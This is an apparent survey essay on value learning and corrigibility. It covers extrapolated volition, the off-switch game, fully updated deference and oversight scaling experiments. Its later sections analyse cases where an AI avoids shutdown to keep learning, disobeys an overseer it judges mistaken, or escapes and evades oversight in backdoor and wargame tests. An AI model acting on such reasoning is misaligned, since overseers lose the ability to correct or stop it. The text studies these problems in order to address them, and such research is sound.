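*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision without helping him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean the choice Fred would have made with that knowledge.

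People's present values also leave many questions unanswered. A hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence has no opinion about how anyone should program it. But he would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is. A system with enough power to change how everyone lives would face many questions that nobody has considered.

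A further reason is that present values may be wrong. Yudkowsky notes that racially segregated buses are within living memory, and he expects that some practice people now consider normal will one day look just as bad. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, add that humanity includes sadists. They also argue that humanity's moral record gives little assurance that an AI aligned with human preferences would prevent a catastrophe rather than cause one.

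*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Tarleton, 2010) presents extrapolation as an alternative to programming any particular moral theory. *Indirect decision theory* condenses the idea by defining the utility of a possible world as how good the author would judge that world to be after an idealised process of reflection.

Under this definition, the process of reflection defines V, so an estimate U can't be right or wrong until somebody specifies that process. In the earlier examples, the household robot's owner already had values V, and the robot's estimate of them could be wrong.

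### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed that the first very powerful AI should work out and act on the coherent extrapolated volition of humankind. The system would model people's minds in as much detail as it needed and then do the following:

1. Correct their factual mistakes, as with Fred and the boxes.
2. Let them think faster and better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week's thought.
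3. Take account of the people they wish they were. Fred wants to kill a man called Steve and says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the system leaves it out of his volition.
4. Let them develop together, since people's values depend partly on the company they keep.
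5. Leave out any desires that they would not want the system to count.
6. Act where the resulting wishes agree. This isn't a simple majority vote, because a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people can outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.
7. Let the result rewrite or replace the whole procedure.

Yudkowsky described three ways an extrapolation can become unreliable. Spread means a person's volition could turn out in several different ways. Muddle means her volition contradicts itself, as when she would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to her as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree, at a medium distance she would need a long education first, and at a long distance she would find it incomprehensible.

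His safeguards follow from these measures. If there is too much spread and muddle, the system must not guess, and should instead leave the problem for a programmer or shut itself down. It should also accept a "no" more readily than a "yes". Suppose people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand. That would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but a decent reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

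Two days after writing this, Yudkowsky no longer regarded the rules that made "yes" harder than "no" as a necessary part of the starting procedure. He worried that they would make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better.

He also thought the system should not argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because they ought to develop their own philosophies instead of asking their extrapolated selves for answers. This would limit the system's influence over people's views, but it would also leave them without the reasoning they need to check its conclusions.

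### Christiano's formalisation

Yudkowsky's description uses terms such as "more the people we wished we were", which no programmer could turn directly into code. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to define the goal precisely. As far as he knew, the result was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restriction, though he did not consider it an adequate way to control AI.

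*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) describes the construction as follows. Designers make a mathematical model of one human brain and specify an environment in which that person could spend centuries thinking about what is good. The system's utility function is whatever function the person would finally choose. Nobody has to run the simulation for that function to be definite, just as the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ is definite even though nobody can calculate it exactly. The system would estimate the function as it estimates any other unknown fact, so better inference would make its estimate more accurate.

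A precise definition can still pick out the wrong function. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger. Designers might leave hunger out of their model of a person's brain because hungry people think less clearly and are less charitable, but people who have never been hungry may care less about those who are. The designers must also choose whose brain to model and how long the person should think. Each choice looks technical but could change what the person concludes after several centuries.

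Christiano returned to indirect normativity with a more practical problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The paper describes an AI that predicts what cameras will show and looks for plans that lead to attractive footage. Some of those plans tamper with the cameras. People could reject such plans if they could get the AI to report what it knows in terms they understand. But they could not judge the very distant future this way, because they would need to know things the AI could not explain in those terms.

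### The same judgements in a different order

The order in which people reflect on their judgements can affect the outcome. Suppose that £200 is enough to save a child's life abroad (an invented figure), and that Maya holds three judgements with different degrees of confidence.

| Judgement | Weight |
|---|---|
| A. She must save a child drowning beside her, even if it ruins her £200 coat | 9 |
| B. She may buy a £200 coat instead of saving a child abroad | 7 |
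| C. A child's distance from her makes no moral difference | 6 |

If distance is the only relevant difference between the two children, Maya can't consistently keep all three judgements. She revises them using a method that looks sensible. She finds a principle that explains two of the judgements and gives it their combined weight. She then drops the third judgement if it conflicts with the principle and weighs less.

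| Judgements she considers first | Principle she adopts | Judgement she drops |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | Save any child, near or far, if it takes no more than £200 (weight 15) | B (weight 7) |
| A and B | Rescue people nearby, but treat help for distant people as optional (weight 16) | C (weight 6) |

A system acting on the first principle would give away Maya's coat money, then the next £200, and perhaps most of her savings, while a system acting on the second would leave her savings alone. Maya began with the same judgements and used the same method both times. Whichever principle she reaches, she now sees the judgement she dropped as an old mistake, so she has little reason to go back to it.

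A better reasoner would compare all three judgements at once and drop C, which has the lowest weight, whatever order they came in. This is an advantage of capability, since a powerful system could compare thousands of judgements that no person could keep in mind. But the weights can also depend on the order. If hearing the case for C first raises Maya's confidence in it from 6 to 8, B becomes the weakest judgement, and the better reasoner drops B instead. Armstrong and Mindermann noted that people assess their own values differently when the order of the questions changes.

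Yudkowsky knew about the problem. He suggested that if one order of extrapolation produced no agreement, the system could try one other order and then give up. He also thought that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to the same final procedure or to several different ones, each best by its own standard. He would accept any of them as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. But someone would still have to judge whether it was good, and each procedure's result would score highly by that procedure's own standard.

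### Different idealisations

The choice of what to improve in a person matters as much as the order of the improvements. Yudkowsky's Fred hopes to become someone who hates nobody, so extrapolating his wish to be a better person removes his desire to kill Steve. If Fred instead admired his ancestors for never forgiving an enemy and was ashamed of his own mildness, the same step would strengthen that desire. Giving him ten years to calm down might then remove it, but giving him a complete list of Steve's offences might not.

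Most people would choose the version of Fred who spares Steve, but they would do so because they already think sparing Steve is better, so the idealisation adds no independent support for their view. Yudkowsky considered extrapolating people's compassion but not their hatred. He replied that the judgement that compassion is good and hatred is bad also comes from people, so the procedure should extrapolate that judgement too. His answer works for people who share that judgement, but the version of Fred who doesn't spare Steve does not share it.

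Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines the theory behind these proposals, which he calls idealizing subjectivism. According to this theory, what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of that person would value. Carlsmith had leaned towards the theory himself, but he identifies three problems with it:

- Circularity. Choosing an idealisation requires a judgement about which changes count as improvements, and values are what the idealisation was supposed to supply.
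- Indeterminacy. Different idealisations can give different answers, and there may be no further fact about which of them is right.
- Passivity. Someone who tries only to discover what an ideal self would want may neglect decisions that only the actual person can make.

He concludes that the theory can't supply a uniquely authoritative standard without strong assumptions about how reflection turns out in practice. People can still make mistakes about how to get what they value, and they can choose how much authority to give to what a wiser version of themselves would think. But he thinks nobody can keep trying forever to approximate the self they would become, because they also have to create that self.

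A value learner therefore cannot resolve some disagreements about its target by learning more. A system could predict perfectly what Fred would want after ten years of calm and what he would want after learning every fact about Steve, and still not know which prediction to act on. Either the designers have to decide, or the system has to follow a rule that the designers wrote, perhaps without realising how much it would determine.

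### Arguments that undermine the starting point

Philosophical arguments can also move a reasoner far from its initial values. Dale and Saad study evolutionary debunking arguments, which use the evolutionary origin of a value as a reason to doubt it. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Richard Joyce, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have good reason to hold it. A debunking argument treats natural selection like the pill, because selection favoured values that helped people's ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

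Some arguments that discredit values by explaining their origins target only a few values. The philosopher François Jaquet argues that people's preference for their own species comes from the same tribal tendencies that make them favour their own group. Many readers will accept this as an argument against favouring their own group, and some will accept it against favouring their own species. But love for friends and family may have a similar origin, and Dale and Saad warn that an AI that learned to argue this way might discard that too. It could also discard the belief that premature death is bad, since natural selection would obviously have favoured that belief.

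Philosophers disagree about where such reasoning should stop, and some reject it from the start because they think it proves too much. Dale and Saad's point does not depend on the arguments being sound. A bad argument can still lead a system to change its values, and even a doubtful one may give designers reason to be less sure of the values they chose.

Keeping the arguments away from a system is unlikely to work. A capable system could find them on the internet or reconstruct them, and it might treat their absence as a sign that its designers were hiding something. If it first encountered them after its designers had finished testing it, its values could change when nobody was checking.

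To train a system on the arguments, designers would need examples of correct responses, but the experts' responses conflict, are often imprecise and rarely spell out what anyone should do. The system might also learn to respond well to each argument individually and still go wrong over a sequence of them. If it has some freedom in how it responds, it could seek out arguments that lead towards values that are easier for it to satisfy.

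A debunking argument can also apply to the system's own values. Those values came from human trainers, who are products of evolution and often influence others by means that have little to do with truth. A system that learned to distrust values with such origins might distrust the ones its designers gave it.

Dale and Saad recommend that systems err on the side of changing their values too little. Responding correctly to a debunking argument wouldn't fix a system that was dangerous for other reasons, but responding badly could make an otherwise safe system dangerous. Their case is theoretical and doesn't establish how often a real system would change its values in this way.

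### What capability adds

A person who reflects for a week might follow a few dozen steps of argument. She would probably discuss them with friends and return to daily life, where a bad conclusion soon causes trouble. A more capable system could follow thousands of steps in an afternoon, many of them using arguments nobody had considered.

Greater capability makes each step of reasoning more reliable, but it also makes longer chains of reasoning possible. Suppose each step has a 99% chance of being sound, and one unsound step spoils the conclusion. A chain of 100 steps then has a 37% chance of being sound. If a better system makes a tenth as many mistakes per step but follows a chain of 1,000 steps, its chance is also about 37%. With 10,000 steps, the chance falls below 0.01%. This model is pessimistic because a careful reasoner can reach a conclusion by several routes and notice when they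 disagree. But it shows why better reasoning need not lead to more reliable conclusions if the system uses its ability to follow longer chains.

More seriously, people may be unable to tell moral insight from moral error. Either can lead a system to a shocking conclusion, supported by a long argument that nobody can follow. In other fields, people can check results they could not have produced. Experts could recognise AlphaGo's Move 37 as good once AlphaGo had won the game, but there is no comparable outcome to show whether a moral conclusion is right.

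Kirgis found a gap between people's moral judgements and those of more capable language models, which is a mild version of this problem. The models might be getting better at moral reasoning or moving away from human values for bad reasons, and we can't tell which by comparing their answers with people's.

Zhu and Lazar's comparison of models' checklists with those of philosophers has a similar limitation. It fairly tests whether a model knows what philosophers know. But a model that found an important consideration the philosophers had missed would get no credit for it, so the test can't measure the ability that matters most for extrapolation.

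Designers could train a system only on texts written before 1800, let it reflect, and see whether it came to oppose slavery. Success would be encouraging, but it would show only that the system could reach conclusions that people now accept. The designers would have no accepted answers for checking its conclusions about the next two centuries, so a system that passed the historical test could get those wrong without anyone noticing.

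These errors also matter more when the system searches hard, because its choice may depend heavily on the part of its conclusion that nobody could check.

### Whether reflection converges

If there are moral truths and good reflection tends to find them, the order of reflection and the choice of idealisation might matter only at first. Maya would eventually notice that her first principle failed in some cases, and both versions of her would reach the same view. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the correct utility function to a bright beacon that travellers can see from any hill. The paper treats such convergence as possible, but not certain enough to bet the future on.

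Moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, does not guarantee convergence, because those truths could be hard to reach from human starting points. The philosopher Sharon Street's debunking argument is that if evolution shaped people's values without regard to independent moral truths, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the values to match them. Street concludes that moral facts depend on people's attitudes. But if they do, people with different attitudes may reach different conclusions without any of them making a mistake.

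Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't depend on moral realism. He thought it unlikely that there was a single moral theory for everyone to discover, but if there was one that any open-minded person would accept, his procedure would find it. His other reason to expect agreement was that many disputes come from factual mistakes, and that hatreds tend to cancel out while the wishes of people who care about everyone add up. Agreement is plausible for emergencies such as preventing a war or a plague, but less so for questions like how much people owe to distant strangers, on which well-informed and kind people still disagree.

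Designers could at least partly test for convergence by running the extrapolation in different orders, with different starting people and different idealisations. They could then let the system act only where the results agreed. This is a sensible use of Yudkowsky's idea of spread, and a more capable system could run many more versions. Agreement would rule out the problem in Maya's case. It would be weaker evidence of truth if every version used the same underlying model, because they could all make the same mistake.

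### Small steps that people endorse

People could change their values a little at a time and approve each change, instead of letting a system reason alone to a distant conclusion. The system would suggest considerations, and people would revise their own values. Current models may be able to help, since even the small ones that Zhu and Lazar tested had enough knowledge to remind someone of points she had overlooked.

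Changing values in small steps is much safer than making a single leap, because people can live with each change for a while and reverse it if it goes badly. But someone can approve every step and still object to the overall change. Suppose Maya divides 100 points of concern between her family and strangers, starting with 80 for her family, and accepts a one-point change whenever she hears a decent argument for it. After 60 changes in strangers' favor, her family gets 20. Maya approved each change when she made it, but she might have been horrified at the start if she had seen the final division.

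Each approval also comes from a person whom the earlier steps have changed. The Maya who gives her family 50 points, not the original Maya, decides whether to go to 49. If there are decent arguments in both directions at every step, the system can determine where she ends up by choosing which to mention, without telling her anything false. A system with more influence can also make a weak argument look decent, as Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments suggest.

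Asking the original Maya about the total change would expose the drift. But if she could veto the change, she might also block real moral progress. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the country in 2000. Some would be appalled that the federal government had forced states to give up slavery, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. Many of the changes they would have rejected came gradually, with each generation accepting a little more than the last.

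A reasonable compromise, based on Yudkowsky's measure of distance, is to extrapolate as far as people could follow with enough education and to treat anything further with suspicion. He could imagine turning the world over to a volition that nobody understood, but he wanted a reason for doing so that people could understand. This limit excludes conclusions that only a more capable mind could reach, which are part of what extrapolation was meant to provide. Staying within it also takes time, because people need months or years to absorb a change in their values, and developers who want to use a system's conclusions immediately have an incentive not to wait.

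### A veto on the result

People could also let the system finish reasoning and then accept or reject the outcome. Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the extrapolated future and answer only yes or no. The programmers could switch the system off but not steer it, since choosing among outcomes would amount to taking over the world. He would have allowed them about three attempts at a procedure, and choosing one of three would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future.

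He also saw that a judge who used this safeguard to reject every shocking outcome would reject the good ones too, because he was sure that something about a good future would horrify people today. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system reaches 100 surprising moral conclusions, of which 70 are insights worth 1 each and 30 are errors worth −10 each.

| How people decide | Insights accepted | Errors accepted | Total value |
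|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 70 | 30 | −230 |
| Reject what shocks them (60% of each kind) | 28 | 12 | −92 |
| Reject 60% of insights and 90% of errors | 28 | 3 | −2 |
| Accept 90% of each kind after hearing the system's case | 63 | 27 | −207 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A veto based on shock reduces the damage, but only because people accept fewer conclusions. Errors still make up 30% of what they accept. To do better, the judges need some ability to tell insights from errors. Even the fairly discerning judges in the third row do no better than if they rejected everything, because each error is so harmful. If the system's explanations are equally persuasive whether its conclusions are right or wrong, most of the protection disappears.

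Caution scores better with these numbers because an error does ten times as much harm as an insight does good. If the harm and the good were equal, accepting everything would score 40 and the discerning judges would score 25. A veto is therefore most valuable where a mistake would be catastrophic or permanent and waiting would do little harm.

Dale and Saad's proposal has the same preference for inaction but doesn't rely on one judge. They suggest a parliament of AI systems that can act only when a large majority, or all, of its members agree. The members would have different moral outlooks, so an argument that misled one would be less likely to mislead the rest. For example, designers could fine-tune three copies of GPT-4 to reason as a utilitarian, a deontologist (who believes in duties that hold whatever the consequences) and a defender of common-sense morality. They could give all three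 fabricated evidence meant to debunk the belief that premature death is bad, then have them vote on whether to kill a hypothetical person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, with one vote against being enough to prevent it.

Humans could also veto the parliament's decisions. Dale and Saad acknowledge that the members might collude or fall into groupthink, and that refusing to act can be dangerous, for example while driving on a motorway. Copies of the same model may also share more assumptions than their assigned philosophies suggest. The parliament is better suited to catching an argument that persuades only members with a particular moral outlook than one that exploits a mistake all the members make.

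Yudkowsky thought the programmers must at some point make their last decision and set the AI irrevocably in motion, so any veto also has to come before then. He expected the system to keep looking for errors afterwards and to change the rules if it predicted that people would regret them. But it would make that prediction with the same model of people's extrapolated values that the Last Judge had been unable to check.

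## Whether people can still correct a more capable learner

Vetoing a system before launch would matter less if people could keep correcting it afterwards. For that, the system must defer to people, which means letting them overrule it, correct it or switch it off, and people must be able to tell when its estimate U is wrong. Uncertainty about what people value gives a learner a reason to defer, but that reason weakens as it learns.

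### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models a person and a robot as two players who share a score. The person knows which reward function sets the score, while the robot has to work it out from what she does. Researchers call this an assistance game. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives an example in which a robot helps someone prepare a recipe that only she knows, and both score 1 if they succeed. The shared score gives her a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without anyone programming either behavior. If she first picks up an ingredient that appears in only one recipe, the robot can start helping sooner.

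Assistance games are hard to solve when there are many possible goals, but *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a method called AssistanceZero that gave effective help in a version of Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *The Specification Trap* raises the more basic objection that the robot can be unsure which utility function a person has, but always assumes she has one. If two things she values have no common measure, the robot will keep looking for an exchange rate that doesn't exist.

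### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal while it is off. The robot in the game tries to do what is best for the person but is uncertain how much she would value a planned action. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her the plan and wait. If it waits, she either allows the action or switches the robot off.

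If a person can switch a robot off and always chooses correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting for her decision. She allows the action when it is good for her and stops it when it is bad, which is also the robot's goal. Even a robot that is very confident in its plan gains from waiting as long as there is some chance that the plan is bad. But the robot has to treat her decision as information about what she wants. If lightning were just as likely to hit the off switch whether the plan was good or bad, the robot would gain nothing by leaving the switch exposed.

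Real overseers make mistakes. Suppose that the action is worth either +10 or −10, that the robot gives +10 a probability of p, and that the overseer makes the wrong choice with probability e. The expected scores are

acting alone: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

deferring: 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

With an overseer who errs 5% of the time, this gives:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting alone | Deferring |
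|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 |

The overseer is right 95% of the time, so the robot stops deferring once its confidence exceeds 95%. Greater capability can make it stop sooner. Better inference raises the robot's confidence, and more complicated plans may raise the overseer's error rate. If she errs 20% of the time, the robot stops deferring once its confidence exceeds 80%.

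If the robot's 99% confidence is accurate, it is right to stop deferring, because the overseer would block more value by mistake than she would protect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool. Overconfidence is dangerous because a robot that is 99% sure of actions that turn out well only 80% of the time still calculates an expected value of 9.8 for acting alone and 9.4 for deferring. The true values are 6 and 7.5, so the robot acts alone when it should defer.

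Designers could make the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. Developers who want a useful product therefore have a reason to reduce the uncertainty that keeps it correctable.

### Obedience as the robot learns

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a long series of orders from someone who sometimes orders the wrong thing. The robot uses each order as evidence about her preferences, then takes the action that is best under its current estimate of them. In simulations with ten possible actions, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. She did better with this robot than with one that always obeyed.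 Milli and colleagues also prove that a robot with a correct model, acting on its average estimate of her preferences, never does worse in expectation than a blindly obedient one.

The result changes when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In the simulations, such a robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant considerations erred towards obedience and still did better than the one that always obeyed.

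Suppose a household robot's model of what its owner cares about includes how clear her desk is and how long tidying takes, but not how her piles are arranged. When she tells it to leave a messy desk alone, the robot can explain her instruction only as a mistake. It may conclude that she makes a lot of mistakes and give her next instruction less weight, when it should conclude that its model is missing something.

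Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to check whether its model leaves out something relevant. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, then calculates how many of those orders it would have followed if each had been its only evidence. A robot of the type they tested should nearly always follow a first order if its model includes everything relevant, so if it would often have disobeyed, it stays obedient. In simulations with a ten-order trial, this improved results when the model left out relevant considerations and did no harm when it didn't.

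### Carey's faulty robot

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, pointed out that this check can fail. Suppose a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one, so it records both as the same action. It will predict its overseer's orders perfectly during the trial and then repeatedly take the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will pass the check and never shut down.

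Carey's main example is a robot whose code may have a plus sign where there should be a minus. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows the risky action's value, but the robot doesn't. There is a 10% chance that the programmers made the sign error, in which case the robot counts the −50 as +54.

| Action | Worth to the person, good case | Worth to the person, bad case | Faulty robot's score, good case | Faulty robot's score, bad case |
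|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky | 2 | −50 | 2 | 54 |

The faulty robot prefers the risky action in both cases, so no order can change what it does. The sign error and the bad case coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever orders the person gives. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey a shutdown order either. Learning which case it is in wouldn't help, since the error is in how it values the cases.

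If the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and switch off a robot that disobeys. The average result is then 0.9. But the robot will avoid situations in which she can use the switch if it can. Rewarding it for shutting down also causes problems. If the reward is large, even a sound robot shuts itself down and does nothing useful. If the reward equals what the robot would otherwise have received, the outcome depends on minor details, such as whether it could put the switch's hardware to some other use.

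Carey chose the 10% and the size of the loss, so the example shows that deference can fail but not how often it would. The example matters because the off-switch theorem assumes a correct model, and people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. The system would also need a reason to keep the module.

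### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot learns about the person's wishes only from whether she uses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide what to do. Yudkowsky regards this as a fundamental obstacle to basing deference on uncertainty. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, sets out the argument.

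A system gives equal probability to three utility functions, and no single outcome scores well on all of them. It begins to favour the first and act on it, then sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. It believes they know which function is right, so it rules out the first and gives each of the other two probability one half.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system can score 100 by the function it pursues, but that the same actions score 0 by the other function. If people shut it down, they will pursue the right function less skilfully than the system would and score 70.

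| What the system does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Pursue one of the two remaining functions | 50 |
| Divide its effort equally between them | 50 |
| Let people shut it down | 70 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which function is right (95% reliably), then pursue it | 95 |

If the system has the option to avoid shutdown, learn what to aim for and then act on it, it prefers to stay on, even before it has learned anything, because it can foresee that it will. Without that option, it accepts shutdown even though it is more skilful than people, because they know what to aim for. Capability makes the option more attractive, since a more capable system can learn more reliably, avoid shutdown more easily and achieve more afterwards.

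If one of the two functions is right, people should be glad to get an expected 95 instead of 70. The danger is that all three are wrong. The system then settles on whichever wrong function best fits the evidence, or on an average of several if it can't tell them apart. From then on it behaves like a system with a fixed, mistaken goal. It also has a reason to stop its programmers from changing its learning rule, because a different rule would lead to a different goal.

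If designers made the system believe that it couldn't find out which function is right, it would have no reason to let people take over. It defers only because it expects people to act on the right function, and in that case it can learn the function by watching them.

### Whether such a system would be right

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) relays an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, whose group at Berkeley developed assistance games. To illustrate the problem, the post describes an AI that is sure people want a universe full of paperclips but doesn't know their favourite colour. It asks them, is told "red" and carries on with its paperclip plan.

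Russell replied that no sensible designer would give the AI starting beliefs that rule out everything people really want. He also disputed that the AI would avoid shutdown in order to learn, because people might object to its continuing to observe, for example if it is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Unless the AI were certain that observing was harmless, it would ask first. If the AI's final values were only slightly wrong, so that people got 99.9% of what they could have had, they would still probably do far better than on their own.

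Yudkowsky answered that a system stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth the effort, even if it is still uncertain, and that it can foresee this point and protect itself in advance. He expects any learning rule that people can currently state to end up far from their true values. Russell's 99.9% figure also depends on the error staying small at the outcomes the system chooses, which strong search makes doubtful. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two mainly disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

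Ivan Vendrov defended the uncertainty approach by distinguishing two cases. He argued that if the true values are among the system's hypotheses and its beliefs are well calibrated, a system that expects shutdown to be bad for people is probably right, and people should want it to stay on. If the true values are missing, the designers have chosen the wrong hypotheses, which is a serious but separate problem. Vendrov was more worried that competition would favour systems that act effectively over systems that form accurate beliefs.

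Christiano responded that this moves the difficulty to specifying what the system would learn from all the evidence it could ever get. Designers would still have to write a procedure that arrives at the right values, and evidence about behaviour can't by itself separate people's values from their mistakes. Many researchers want a system to defer to people because they doubt that anyone can write such a procedure, and they hoped deference would protect people from a bad one. Uncertainty stops providing that protection once the system has learned all it can. Christiano allowed that the approach could still be useful if that point is far away.

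Vendrov is right that refusing to defer isn't always a fault. But people outside the system would struggle to tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one, because a system with the wrong hypotheses would be just as confident. One reader suggested running the learning procedure as far as possible and inspecting the learned values before giving them to a powerful system. That is a sensible precaution on either view, if people can recognise errors in those values.

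### Making deference a separate value

Designers could instead make deference a separate value, so that it doesn't depend on the system's doubt about its other values. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes one value for obeying commands and another for preserving people's access to the off switch. Honesty supports both, since a truthful system can't use false claims to persuade people to press the switch. The paper also proves that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent. A system can do harm without interfering with its off switch, so people still have to know when to use it.

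This brings back direct specification for one part of the system, because designers would have to define "obey" and "access to the switch" without loopholes. Training may offer another route. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Christiano's idea that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could produce systems that stay correctable. Such a system would need to learn only that people want to be able to correct it, which is much less than learning all of human values. But it would have to keep accepting correction in situations unlike its training, including ones where it could resist successfully.

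### When the system knows things that people don't

Sharing the person's goals doesn't guarantee deference, even if she never makes a mistake with the information she has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an AI that helps someone delete files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

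| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crashes the computer) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the AI always asks before running the code, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because the code is worth −1 to her on average. A user with version 2.0 should agree, because it is worth 2 on average. These choices give an overall average of 1. The best pair of strategies raises this to 1.75 by having the AI run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code. The user can then infer from a request that the code is modern, and refuse if it would crash her computer.

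If the AI could tell her which code it had, she would allow only compatible code, the average would rise to 2, and the AI could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, a system that can communicate everything it has observed loses nothing by leaving the decision to a rational person. Partial remedies, such as giving the person more information, giving the AI less, or letting them exchange a limited message, sometimes make the AI defer less often.

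The model covers a single decision and assumes that asking takes no time or effort. A highly capable system would probably have a great deal of information that people lack, and could explain only some of it in a way they could follow. People would then need help to understand what they were approving.

### Debate and critiques

AI systems could provide that help. Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker overseer, such as a person, can supervise a stronger system. In debate, which Irving and colleagues introduced in 2018, two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. As the systems get better at making misleading arguments, they should also get better at exposing them. In a simpler version, called critique, one system answers, another points out faults, and the judge decides.

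Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one system argues for an answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that everyday use of AI is structured like consultancy, because a person often has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. In earlier experiments, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, and judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate. The consultant caused many of the human judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

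Those experiments often gave the debaters an advantage over the judges, such as access to a text the judges couldn't see. Without such an advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, according to the review of earlier research in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

### How oversight changes as the gap widens

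In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues measured how an overseer's success depends on the difference in capability between it and the system it oversees. They had language models of varying strength play four games in which one side tries to get past the other. They rated each model's skill in each role using Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about 9% of the time. For general capability, they used the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They then estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher in general capability.

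| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group of six | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that a model has put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Success generally fell further as the gap widened. Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing, although it looks much safer than the others.

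The effect of greater capability depended on the game. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models made better overseers but were no better at defeating oversight. In Mafia, capability helped both sides but helped the overseers more. In Backdoor Code, it helped the attacker more, because stronger models were more likely to write a fault that worked, not because they hid their faults better. Designers may therefore be able to choose tasks that favour the overseer.

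People could also close a large capability gap in stages, by trusting a weak model to oversee a slightly stronger one, then using that model to oversee the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. As an example with invented ratings, suppose each point of general capability adds one point of skill as either overseer or overseen, and the total gap is 400 points.

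| Number of stages | Even game | Game that gives the overseer a 600-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 82.6% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 80.3% |

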